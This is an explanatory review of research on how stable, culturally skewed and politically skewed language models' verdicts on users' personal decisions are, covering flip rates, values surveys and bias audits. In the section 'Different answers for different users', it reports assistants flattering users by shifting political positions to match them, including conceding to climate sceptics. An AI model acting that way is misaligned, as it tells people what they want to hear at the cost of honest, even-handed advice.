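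To correct for order effects, Yin and colleagues raise the temperature and ask the same question many times in both orders. Random variation sometimes outweighs the advantage of coming first, and this happens more often when the better option is second, so the better option wins more than half the time overall. In eight of twelve colour comparisons, this method revealed a preference in the models that the order had hidden. The researchers had picked pairs that were close in quality and whose outcome flipped with the order, so the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is. But it shows that order can lead a model to recommend an option it otherwise ranks lower, which should concern a user who asks whether to take job A or job B.

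Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did little better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them and found an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the sample from their format tests. Their cleanest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict across all three structured formats in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 61.3% of cases, and its ordinary version in 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 78.4%, well above GPT-4.1's 58.9%, but the two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. All of these models are several generations old, and current ones may be more consistent.

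### Where verdicts are least stable

Verdicts flipped most often when the model had originally blamed everyone or no one. The paper reports a flip rate for "no one at fault" of 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another, but at either rate this verdict was far less stable than one that blamed the other party. Reasonable people tend to disagree about such cases. People may also be most likely to bring these cases to an assistant, since few of us ask for advice when the answer is obvious. An average over all posts could therefore overstate how stable a model's verdicts are on the cases users bring to it.

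How much a model's verdicts vary when it judges the same text repeatedly may help predict whether a rewrite would flip its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 posts 15 times and measured the spread of its verdicts on each post as normalised entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln 5, where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The score is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 when they divide evenly among the five verdicts. A ten-to-five split between two verdicts scores about 0.4. Their statistical model predicts that a rewrite will flip 35% to 55% of verdicts at a score of 0.4 and 15% to 25% at 0.05.

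The paper's abstract gives correlations between this score and the flip rate of 0.37 to 0.71 across models, but the body gives a range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. For the lower figures, the researchers measured the spread on runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so no run contributed to both numbers. Using the same runs for both would tend to produce higher correlations, which may explain the abstract's figures, though the paper doesn't say so. The lower figures are safer to rely on, and they suggest that for GPT-4.1, agreement between reruns is only a weak sign that a verdict will stay the same after rewording.

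A user could also get a different verdict from a different model. On the same posts, pairs of the four models agreed 70.8% of the time on average, ranging from 63.4% to 77.3% depending on the pair.

### When a verdict ought to change

A new detail can justify a different verdict if it is a reason for or against the choice, or evidence of such a reason. For example, if the woman adds that her employer will hold her job open for a year, resigning looks like a worse idea, and an assistant should take that into account.

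The order and labels of two options give no evidence about whether the user's choice was mistaken. Neither does the narrator's grammatical person, provided that the retelling loses nothing else. Persuasive cues sometimes do. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is some evidence about how the narrator treats people. "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" is weaker evidence, since she chose whom to ask and they heard only her side. Some of the 10.8% of verdicts that flipped after a persuasive cue may therefore have flipped for good reason.

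Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied details that might well be good reasons to change a verdict. They used 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to achieve some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or changed the strangers at risk into the narrator's own family. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options so that format effects would largely cancel out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

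Whether these shifts are justified depends on the detail and on the assessor's values. Many people think a parent may do things for her own child that she may not do for a stranger, but a strict impartialist would call the same shift a bias. Anyone would assume that hostages are terrified, so describing their screams adds little, and a verdict that changes because of that description looks more like the one about the cup of tea. Stating the benefit should matter only if the original wording left it unclear.

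Added details also shifted human judgments. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family tie shifted answers by 12.2 points, the vivid suffering by 10.5 and the stated benefit by 8.3, whereas most models responded most strongly to the stated benefit. A model could also match people on the original dilemmas without responding to new details as they did. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey's verdicts on 65% of the dilemmas and OpenHermes, a small model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three kinds of detail. These comparisons are rough because they use only 20 dilemmas.

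Sauter and Schirmer did not add irrelevant sentences as a control, so part of the shift could have occurred with any change to the text. This is probably not the main explanation, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions, whereas nearly all of Sauter and Schirmer's 22 models moved towards breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer could also make one small Llama model more or less sensitive by adjusting its internal activations, though this modestly reduced its general abilities. Developers may therefore come to decide how strongly an assistant reacts to a family tie.

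Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves within a single moral theory. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three questions in the spirit of duty-based ethics, three about outcomes and three about character. They put these to three fairly small models, used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into formal logic, and compared the answers within each theory in pairs. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78%, represents seven of nine pairs for one scenario under one theory. Across the whole study, their tables imply 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%, and two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had none.

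The scenario with the 78% rate concerns an elderly mother with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is. He died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One duty-based question is whether it is right to lie to her and so break the duty to tell the truth. Another is whether it is right to tell her the truth when there is also a duty to protect her from harm. The two questions concern opposite acts and draw attention to different duties, so a thoughtful person might well stress different things in answering them.

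One of the conflicts is also doubtful. A Llama model wrote in one answer that the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences, and in another that the decision depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, while considering long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two statements aren't logically equivalent, but someone could sensibly believe both. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves.

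### From flips to a minimum error rate

The rule that a judge's error rate is at least half its flip rate follows from a short calculation. Take two presentations of each case that deserve the same verdict. Let e₁ be the share of cases that the judge gets wrong in one presentation, e₂ the share it gets wrong in the other, and d the share in which its two verdicts differ. Whenever the verdicts differ, at least one of them is wrong. The share of cases with at least one wrong verdict can't be larger than e₁ + e₂, so:

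d ≤ e₁ + e₂, and therefore (e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ d / 2

For the point-of-view rewrites, a flip rate of 24.3% means an average error rate of at least about 12%. If only changes between blaming and clearing the narrator count, the flip rate is about 13% and the minimum average error rate is about 7%. The same reasoning applies when two models judge identical text. Pairs of models disagreed on 29.2% of posts on average, so their average error rate was at least 14.6%.

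The two versions may not share a single right verdict, either because the rewrite removed a real reason for the verdict or because two verdicts are equally defensible. If this happens in a share r of cases, the minimum falls to (d − r) / 2. If r were 10%, the figure for point of view would drop from about 12% to about 7%. Nobody has measured r, and it could be large among posts where the choice is between blaming everyone and blaming no one.

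The minimum is also an average over first-person and third-person presentations. A model might be right about every first-person story and wrong about 24.3% of the third-person ones, in which case someone who writes about her own life would get no wrong judgments. It is just as possible that all the errors are in the first-person stories.

A flip rate doesn't give a useful upper bound on the error rate. When a verdict has only two possible values, exactly one of two differing verdicts is right, so the average error rate is d/2 + b, where d is the flip rate and b is the share of cases in which the judge is wrong both times. A consistency test measures d but cannot detect b. With a flip rate of 13%, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to about 93%, and with a flip rate of zero, anywhere from 0% to 100%.

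The minimum error rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed mistakes. Suppose 100 people each describe a decision in two ways, 90 of the decisions are sound, and an assistant's verdict flips in 14 cases and is otherwise correct. If all 14 flips concern sound decisions, the assistant wrongly says "mistake" in 14 of its 180 verdicts on sound decisions, a false-alarm rate of about 8%, and misses no mistakes. If ten of the flips instead concern the ten mistaken decisions, the false-alarm rate is only about 2%, but the assistant misses the mistake in 10 of its 20 verdicts on those decisions. The flip rate is 14% in both cases.

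## Cultural skew in the values behind a verdict

Consistency tests can't detect skew, a steady lean towards one group's values. Researchers look for it by giving models surveys that people in many countries have already answered.

### How researchers place a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey has collected people's views on religion, politics, family and work around the world since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to map national cultures on two axes. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, obedience and family norms, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and participation in public life.

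*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, attitudes to homosexuality and to abortion, national pride, priorities for the country, and an index of autonomy based on what children should learn. Researchers turn people's answers into a score on each axis and average the scores to get a country's position. They then ask a model the same questions and score its answers the same way. None of the ten measures concerns caring for parents or giving up a job, so a model's position is only indirect evidence of how it would judge the woman's choice.

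According to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of cultural values in 2024 and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Models tend to resemble populations that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). According to *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), WEIRD societies tend to put individual rights and personal choice first, while many others give more weight to duty and obligations to the community.

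Newer models show a similar lean. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked models to answer as a typical human. They plot the position of one, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how "a population of adults" would answer. On average, the replies were 0.49 to 0.62 map units from the real positions of 40 countries. Guessing the centre of the map for every country would have given a smaller average error, about 0.40, so the models' default answers aren't a neutral average of the world's.

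### Less variety than people show

A country's position on the map averages the answers of people who disagree with one another. When Abels and colleagues simulated 2,000 respondents for each version of their prompt, many of the simulated respondents had the same position, while real respondents from the same countries were spread widely. A model that gets a country's average right can therefore still misjudge most people there.

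Models also choose alike when they have to pick an action. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions whose options each expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or achievement. They counted how often ten American and Chinese models chose each value. The counts for any two models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

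Some of the variation between people is chance, since each person's profile rested on only about 107 answers and people repeated their earlier choice on 69.4% of the scenarios that came up twice. The models' near-perfect match covers only ten overall totals, and two models with the same totals can still disagree about many individual cases, as the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study did. Even so, a user who consults a second company's assistant may get an opinion based on much the same priorities. Those priorities also matched the Americans' average almost exactly, at 0.99, so the models reproduced the typical participant but not the differences between participants.

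### What naming a country changes

An assistant that knows where a user lives could try to apply local values. When Daryani and colleagues named the country, the models' average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 map units. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, by at most 0.12 units. The error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. The models also reflected outdated values, on average matching a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year to the prompt did not correct this.

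Abels and colleagues found that country prompts were less effective, as answers moved towards the target country but consistently fell short of it. This may be partly because they chose nine of their ten countries from the outer edge of the map, where a model that underestimates cultural differences will make the largest errors. They also tested several small models, whereas Daryani and colleagues tested only leading ones.

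To reach a verdict, an assistant needs to know how a country's people judge particular conduct, which is harder than knowing the country's broad values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants had judged how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of ten situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then estimated each society's average rating.

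The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary acts like talking. Asking in the local language helped a little, but even in Arabic, none of the four models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

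Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the behaviour without naming a society. For three of the four models, the answers were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States ranked second. The answers matched Americans' actual responses less well, and between 3 and 23 other societies were closer. By default, these models seem to apply a picture of American norms that isn't especially accurate even for Americans.

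### How far the survey results can be trusted

These studies assume that a model's survey answers reflect something stable about the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and two others, and all three failed. The other two were that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest, and that prompts can reliably make a model take a culture's point of view.

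Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that how a model's answers are obtained can greatly affect how closely they match a population's. He gave four small models 143 questions and measured the average squared difference between their answers and those of real populations. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. A Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning before answering differed from Americans by 0.022 when its answers were sampled with some randomness, and by 0.188 when it always took the most likely next word. The same model could therefore look fairly close to Americans, or further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

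A model can closely match a population's answers to individual questions and still differ in how those answers correlate. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such correlations in models and populations. The Mistral setup with the closest average answers differed more from Americans in its correlations than any two of the populations he studied differed from each other. An assistant could therefore be wrong when it infers a user's view of family from her view of religion.

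Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of the apparent difference between models is noise. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings that varied the tone and the description of the respondent, and repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

The noise exceeded the differences between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of the 117 scorable cases, or 42%. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Two models had no position on the map because they refused to answer some questions about homosexuality, abortion and national pride, which are among the questions that best separate cultures.

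This is a serious problem for claims that one company's model is more Western than another's, and for reading a model's precise position off the map. It is a smaller problem for the claim that models share a lean. The ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from one another, so a real lean that all of them shared equally would shrink the denominator and raise the ratio. Nguyen and Ahmad found that all ten models they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, but they tested only in English, and most of their models were small.

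The finding that models underestimate cultural differences in everyday norms is also robust. Eriksson and colleagues changed the question and the response scale, and all four models still made societies look too similar under every version. Their data come from a different survey, unconnected to the map. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the skew fairly well, but not its size for any particular model.

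Even accurate survey measurements of a model's values are a poor guide to its advice. Huang and colleagues gave their models a standard values questionnaire as well as the Reddit scenarios. A model's questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with its choices in the scenarios, at 0.32 on average. The figure for people was 0.41, so the gap isn't unique to models.

### From survey answers to advice

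Few studies test the advice itself. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten dilemmas about family, marriage, religion and work. In one, which is close to the woman's, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing and struggling, and the younger siblings can't manage alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to users from ten countries, some of whom wrote in their own language or stated where they were from. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced.

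Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey values for each country and reports that the advice was too individualist by 0.76 points on average. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. Advice on challenging a manager was slightly too collectivist. Advice for Japan was also too collectivist, by 0.43 points, which he attributes to outdated stereotypes.

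The survey values are too rough to support these gaps. He compares the eldest child's dilemma with a survey item on obedience, and arranged marriage with one on divorce. Some countries also have a value of exactly 1 or 5, which he explains as a national average at the end of the survey's scale, but that would require every respondent there to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries, in which case the values aren't comparable with the scores for advice.

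The scores can still be compared with one another. Averaging the results by country gives about 3.0 for India and between 3.6 and 4.3 for the other nine countries. Japan's average is about 3.7, so its users also received individualist advice. The apparent reversal for Japan depends on the survey value. For Nigeria, the plain English dilemmas scored 4.17 on average, and adding a sentence saying the user was from Nigeria lowered this to about 3.8. The models adjusted their advice to the stated nationality, but it stayed on the individualist side.

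Even this evidence is weak. It comes from a single author and ten invented dilemmas, with machine translations and no real users. The two scoring models' ratings agreed only moderately, and both models were given the user's country, which could have biased their scores.

Other studies also suggest a cultural skew, but none of them counts how often a model calls the same choice a mistake for users from different countries. When several culturally different options were all legitimate, the models in *CCD-Bench* (2025) tended to choose those associated with Nordic and Germanic countries, though they were prompted only in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral judgments of 13 models differed substantially between six languages. In *NormAd* (2024), an early test of whether models could judge conduct by national norms, most did badly when someone neither followed nor broke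 a norm. They were right about 42% of such cases, compared with 98% for people. A model that can't recognise these cases may find fault where there is none.

### Whether local opinion is the right standard

A gap between a model's values and a country's isn't necessarily an error. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 answered "never" when asked whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife. In the World Values Survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand gave that answer, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. Few people would want an assistant to close that gap by telling a woman in Tajikistan that her husband's violence is sometimes justified.

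Zhou and colleagues tested whether less WEIRD models give more answers that conflict with human rights. They gave five older models World Values Survey questions and had three models check the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had the highest violation rate (15.6%), and GPT-4 had the lowest (11.9%). The pattern among the other three models is weak. GPT-3.5, which they describe as the most WEIRD, had almost the same rate as the much less WEIRD Qwen (13.9% and 14.0%), and Llama-3 had a higher rate than Qwen (14.7%) despite being more WEIRD.

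The checking is also open to question, because the three models that did it were among the five being tested. They matched human judgments on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of those answers were violations, a checker that never reported a violation would have matched on 86%. The study shows why developers can't treat agreement with the local majority as the goal on every question, but it doesn't show that making a model less Western makes it worse.

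Caring for a parent differs from domestic violence because people can reasonably rank it above or below a career, and neither ranking puts anyone's rights at stake. On such questions, the user's own values are the best standard for judging her choice.

### One resignation, two sets of values

Suppose that resigning would cost the woman 6 points in career and pension and be worth 5 points in care for her father. Let w be the weight a person gives to care, and 1 − w the weight she gives to career and pension. Resigning is the better choice when:

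5w > 6(1 − w), which means w > 6/11, or about 0.55

The woman gives care a weight of 0.7, so resigning has a weighted gain of 3.5 and a weighted loss of 1.8, and is the right choice for her. An assistant that gives care a weight of 0.4 calculates a gain of 2.0 and a loss of 3.6, and tells her she is making a mistake. By her own values this verdict is a false alarm, although it rests on the same facts as her decision. Even an assistant that weighted the two values equally would tell her not to resign, since the gain would be 2.5 and the loss 3.0.

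The same skew also causes the assistant to miss mistakes. Another daughter might give care a weight of 0.7 but keep her job because her husband insists. Her choice is wrong by her own values, but the assistant will approve of it.

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns face this decision, and all of them choose in line with their own values. In the first town, 30 give care enough weight to resign, and in the second, 70 do. An assistant that gives care a weight of 0.4 raises 30 false alarms in the first town and 70 in the second. If it learns where users live and adopts the second town's average weight of, say, 0.6, it will approve of the 70 who resign there but tell the other 30 that keeping their jobs is a mistake. False alarms in the second town fall from 70 to 30, but they now affect the people who differ from their neighbours, who might include an eldest child who wants to take the job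 abroad.

The numbers are invented, and people rarely hold their values as fixed weights on a common scale. Someone might also object that children have a real duty to their parents, or a real right to their own lives, whatever they value. On that view, the assistant errs only if the weight it uses is wrong, which surveys can't determine.

The assistant could instead ask the woman how much each thing matters to her. Abels and colleagues found some support for relying on people's values over their nationality. They turned survey respondents' answers into short descriptions of each person's values, then had models answer other questions as that person would. Averaged over a country, these answers were closer to the real ones than when the models were given only the country, and the largest improvements came in places such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the description of someone's values helped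 only modestly. Abels and colleagues warn that these results, which concern national averages, don't imply accurate predictions about any one person.

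## Political skew and what it does to advice

People with the same job and religion can still disagree about whether a family should keep a gun at home. If an assistant leans towards one side of politics, it may raise more false alarms for people on the other. Researchers have measured models' political lean in several ways, but mostly by asking about policies and parties, which differs from asking whether a particular father should buy a pistol.

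### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The Political Compass is a popular online test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They respond to 62 statements, such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral", by choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that early studies that gave models this test or similar surveys mostly found a left lean. Röttger and colleagues objected in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that the results depend on exact phrasing. Even changing "agree or disagree" to "disagree or agree" may change a model's answer.

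Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, dealt with this problem by deliberately varying the format. They gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, which combined 14 languages with different instructions, answer labels and option orders. They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. A model that picks the first option, "strongly disagree", for every statement scores 4.36 towards authoritarian on a scale from −10 to 10. The researchers reversed the options and labels in some configurations so that habits like this would cancel out.

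The larger models still leaned left and libertarian. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in that direction, and slightly fewer of the largest Qwen's, compared with the 50% expected from a model that ignored the statements. The smallest Gemma model stayed at 50%. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" nearly 80% of the time, but landed near the centre of the compass because its answers pointed in opposite directions. A score near zero can therefore mean that the test has picked up hardly any signal, rather than that the model is moderate. Zero also isn't a neutral point, since the test dates from 2001 and its centre need not match the average opinion of any public.

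Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then gave far fewer strong answers (21% on economic statements, down from 61%), but 64% of its economic answers leaned left, down from 71%. The direction of its answers on social statements hardly changed. If advice works the same way, telling an assistant to be neutral might soften its verdicts without changing which choices it judges to be mistaken.

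Researchers can give every model the same fixed questionnaire thousands of times, so they can detect even a small political lean. The results reveal much less about how a model behaves elsewhere. When Debevc and colleagues gave models political roles to play, the models' positions on the political compass moved by several points, but their judgments of whether a text was hate speech changed only modestly. A 2026 study by Barmettler, cited by Timoneda, found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

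Forced choices can also make a slight preference look extreme. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI (2025) showed six models pairs of statements that differed only in the party or politician they named, and asked which was more plausible. The models linked Democrats with positive statements 600 times and Republicans 48 times. The direction is clear, but a model that rates one statement slightly more plausible will choose it every time, as will a model with a strong preference. The researchers report "bias" rates of 92% to 100%, which mostly show that the models rarely refused to choose.

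Some later designs don't use fixed answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) has models play a role over several turns and checks whether paraphrasing the scenario changes the political score. Lerner and Yvon ask no questions and instead measure how well ten models predict the text of different parties. In party manifestos, the models predicted social democrats best and nationalists worst. They also predicted conservatives better than parties to the left of the social democrats, so this looks more like familiarity with mainstream parties than a preference for the left. Predicting a party's sentences well also doesn't mean that a model agrees with them.

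### Answers that people rate

Another approach is to let models answer freely and ask people on both sides to judge the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues. The raters stated their own position on each issue and did not know which model had written the answer.

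Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by how much each side approves of it. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Suppose one answer scores 0.80 with liberals and 0.50 with conservatives, a second scores 0.70 and 0.68, and a third scores 0.40 with both. The third is discarded because both sides approve of the second more. The second is the neutral answer because its gap is 0.02, while the first's is 0.30.

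By this measure, the ordinary answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick leaned liberal on average, while those of Grok 4.1 did not. The lean varied by issue, and most models leaned conservative on a few. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the disagreement did best. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and it was less than 10% below people's approval of answers arguing for their own side.

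This is encouraging, since even partisans seem to accept an assistant that declines to take sides on contested values. But the raters judged answers about public policy. A woman who asks whether to have a fourth child may want more than a paragraph for and a paragraph against. Stray and colleagues also chose only issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

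### Developers' tests and independent checks

Developers mostly test their models by changing the political slant of a request and comparing the replies. They have a commercial reason to score well. Stray and colleagues note that the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

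Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that such prompts can matter.

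Claude was also grading itself, though GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Two models may agree more than people do because they are more careful, or because they overlook the same things. In some of the cases where the models disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

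OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five slants each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for opinions the model presented as its own, one-sided coverage, language that inflamed or dismissed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the older GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

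OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code, so the estimate is little help in judging how often responses are biased when users raise political topics.

An independent study led by the Center for AI Safety, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter standard and found much lower scores. The researchers asked models to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of replies against a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and uneven demands for evidence. Grok 4.1 Fast had the most consistent rhetoric of the leading models, at 47.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, GPT-5.5 38.0% and Grok 4.3 25.2%.

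In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, criticising particular laws and movements instead. Most of the gap between these scores and Anthropic's probably comes from what each test counts as bias. Anthropic warns that models will look less even-handed on tests that cover more dimensions. Comparing paired answers is also fair only if the two subjects deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so fair accounts of them may need different numbers of caveats.

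### Different answers for different users

These tests give each model one score, so they don't measure whether it treats users differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems in which scripted users differed only in their politics. Each user revealed their views in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

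On abortion, GPT took a position and matched it to the user's, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not simply agree with them. Grok sided with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. All six models agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on politics were able to express a preference. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

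Timoneda found that the systems inferred users' overall ideology from what they had said. After accommodating a user's views on abortion, Grok also accommodated the views it inferred on gun control, which the user had not mentioned. A man who mentions his church and his hunting trips before asking whether to homeschool his children may therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks the same question without that background.

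An assistant can also treat people unequally by doubting one person's account but not another's. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models invented scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, then swapped the countries' names. When the countries were real rivals, two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of one version but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, for example by calling the described events factually wrong. The other five models did so in at most 2.8% of pairs. Both Qwen models, which are Chinese, were also much less even-handed in scenarios that involved China.

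Some unevenness has nothing to do with politics, since two long replies always differ a little. Abboud and colleagues therefore ran the same test on fictional countries and on real countries with no recent conflict. All seven models treated rival countries more unevenly than these controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale. A human check and a second judge model broadly supported the result.

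Abboud and colleagues did not study personal advice, but a similar problem could arise there. Suppose two users plan to resign. One says her manager punished her for organising a union, and the other says his union punished him for refusing to strike. An assistant that accepts the first account but doubts the second may call only the second user's plan a mistake, even if it would rate both plans equally after accepting both accounts.

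### Personal choices with a political side

Many people, at least in the United States, associate certain private decisions with one political side or the other, including owning a gun, home schooling, refusing a vaccine, changing gender, having a large family and organising a union. A model's views on policy don't determine how it will judge these decisions. Someone can support the right to own guns and still think his depressed brother shouldn't have one, or support legal abortion and still think a particular woman would regret hers.

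OpenAI's test comes close to such choices with questions about young motherhood, including one that asks why the media are so opposed to women having children young and what women should do. The test grades answers for slant but doesn't record whether the model calls anyone's decision a mistake. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) includes questions that ask the model to decide, such as "I discovered I'm unexpectedly pregnant. Should I keep the baby?" An answer could reveal a lean, but the question doesn't indicate what the woman wants, so nobody could judge whether the answer was right for her.

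A researcher could measure political skew by comparing a model's verdicts on opposite choices, such as one father's wish to buy a pistol after a burglary and another's wish to sell the pistol he inherited. But buying and selling a gun have different consequences, so even an unbiased judge might object to one more often than the other.

It may be better to keep the choice the same and change the user's values. In one version, the father says being able to defend his family matters most to him. In the other, he says he worries most about accidents and is buying the pistol because his brother keeps pressing him to. The facts about burglaries and accidents are identical, but the purchase suits the first father's values much better than the second's. An assistant that gives both fathers the same verdict may be using its own values, or it may be treating the risk as decisive under either set of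 values. Testing many choices from both sides of politics would help distinguish these explanations. If the values the assistant ignored were mainly conservative, or mainly liberal, that would be strong evidence of skew.

### When one side has the facts wrong

Suppose a mother refuses the measles vaccine for her son because she believes it causes autism. The belief is false, and telling her so is not political bias, even if most people who share it vote the same way. Another mother accepts that the vaccine is safe and effective but objects to the school requiring it. Her objection is about liberty, so evidence that the vaccine is safe doesn't address it. An assistant could still point out that refusing the vaccine exposes her son, and perhaps other children, to measles.

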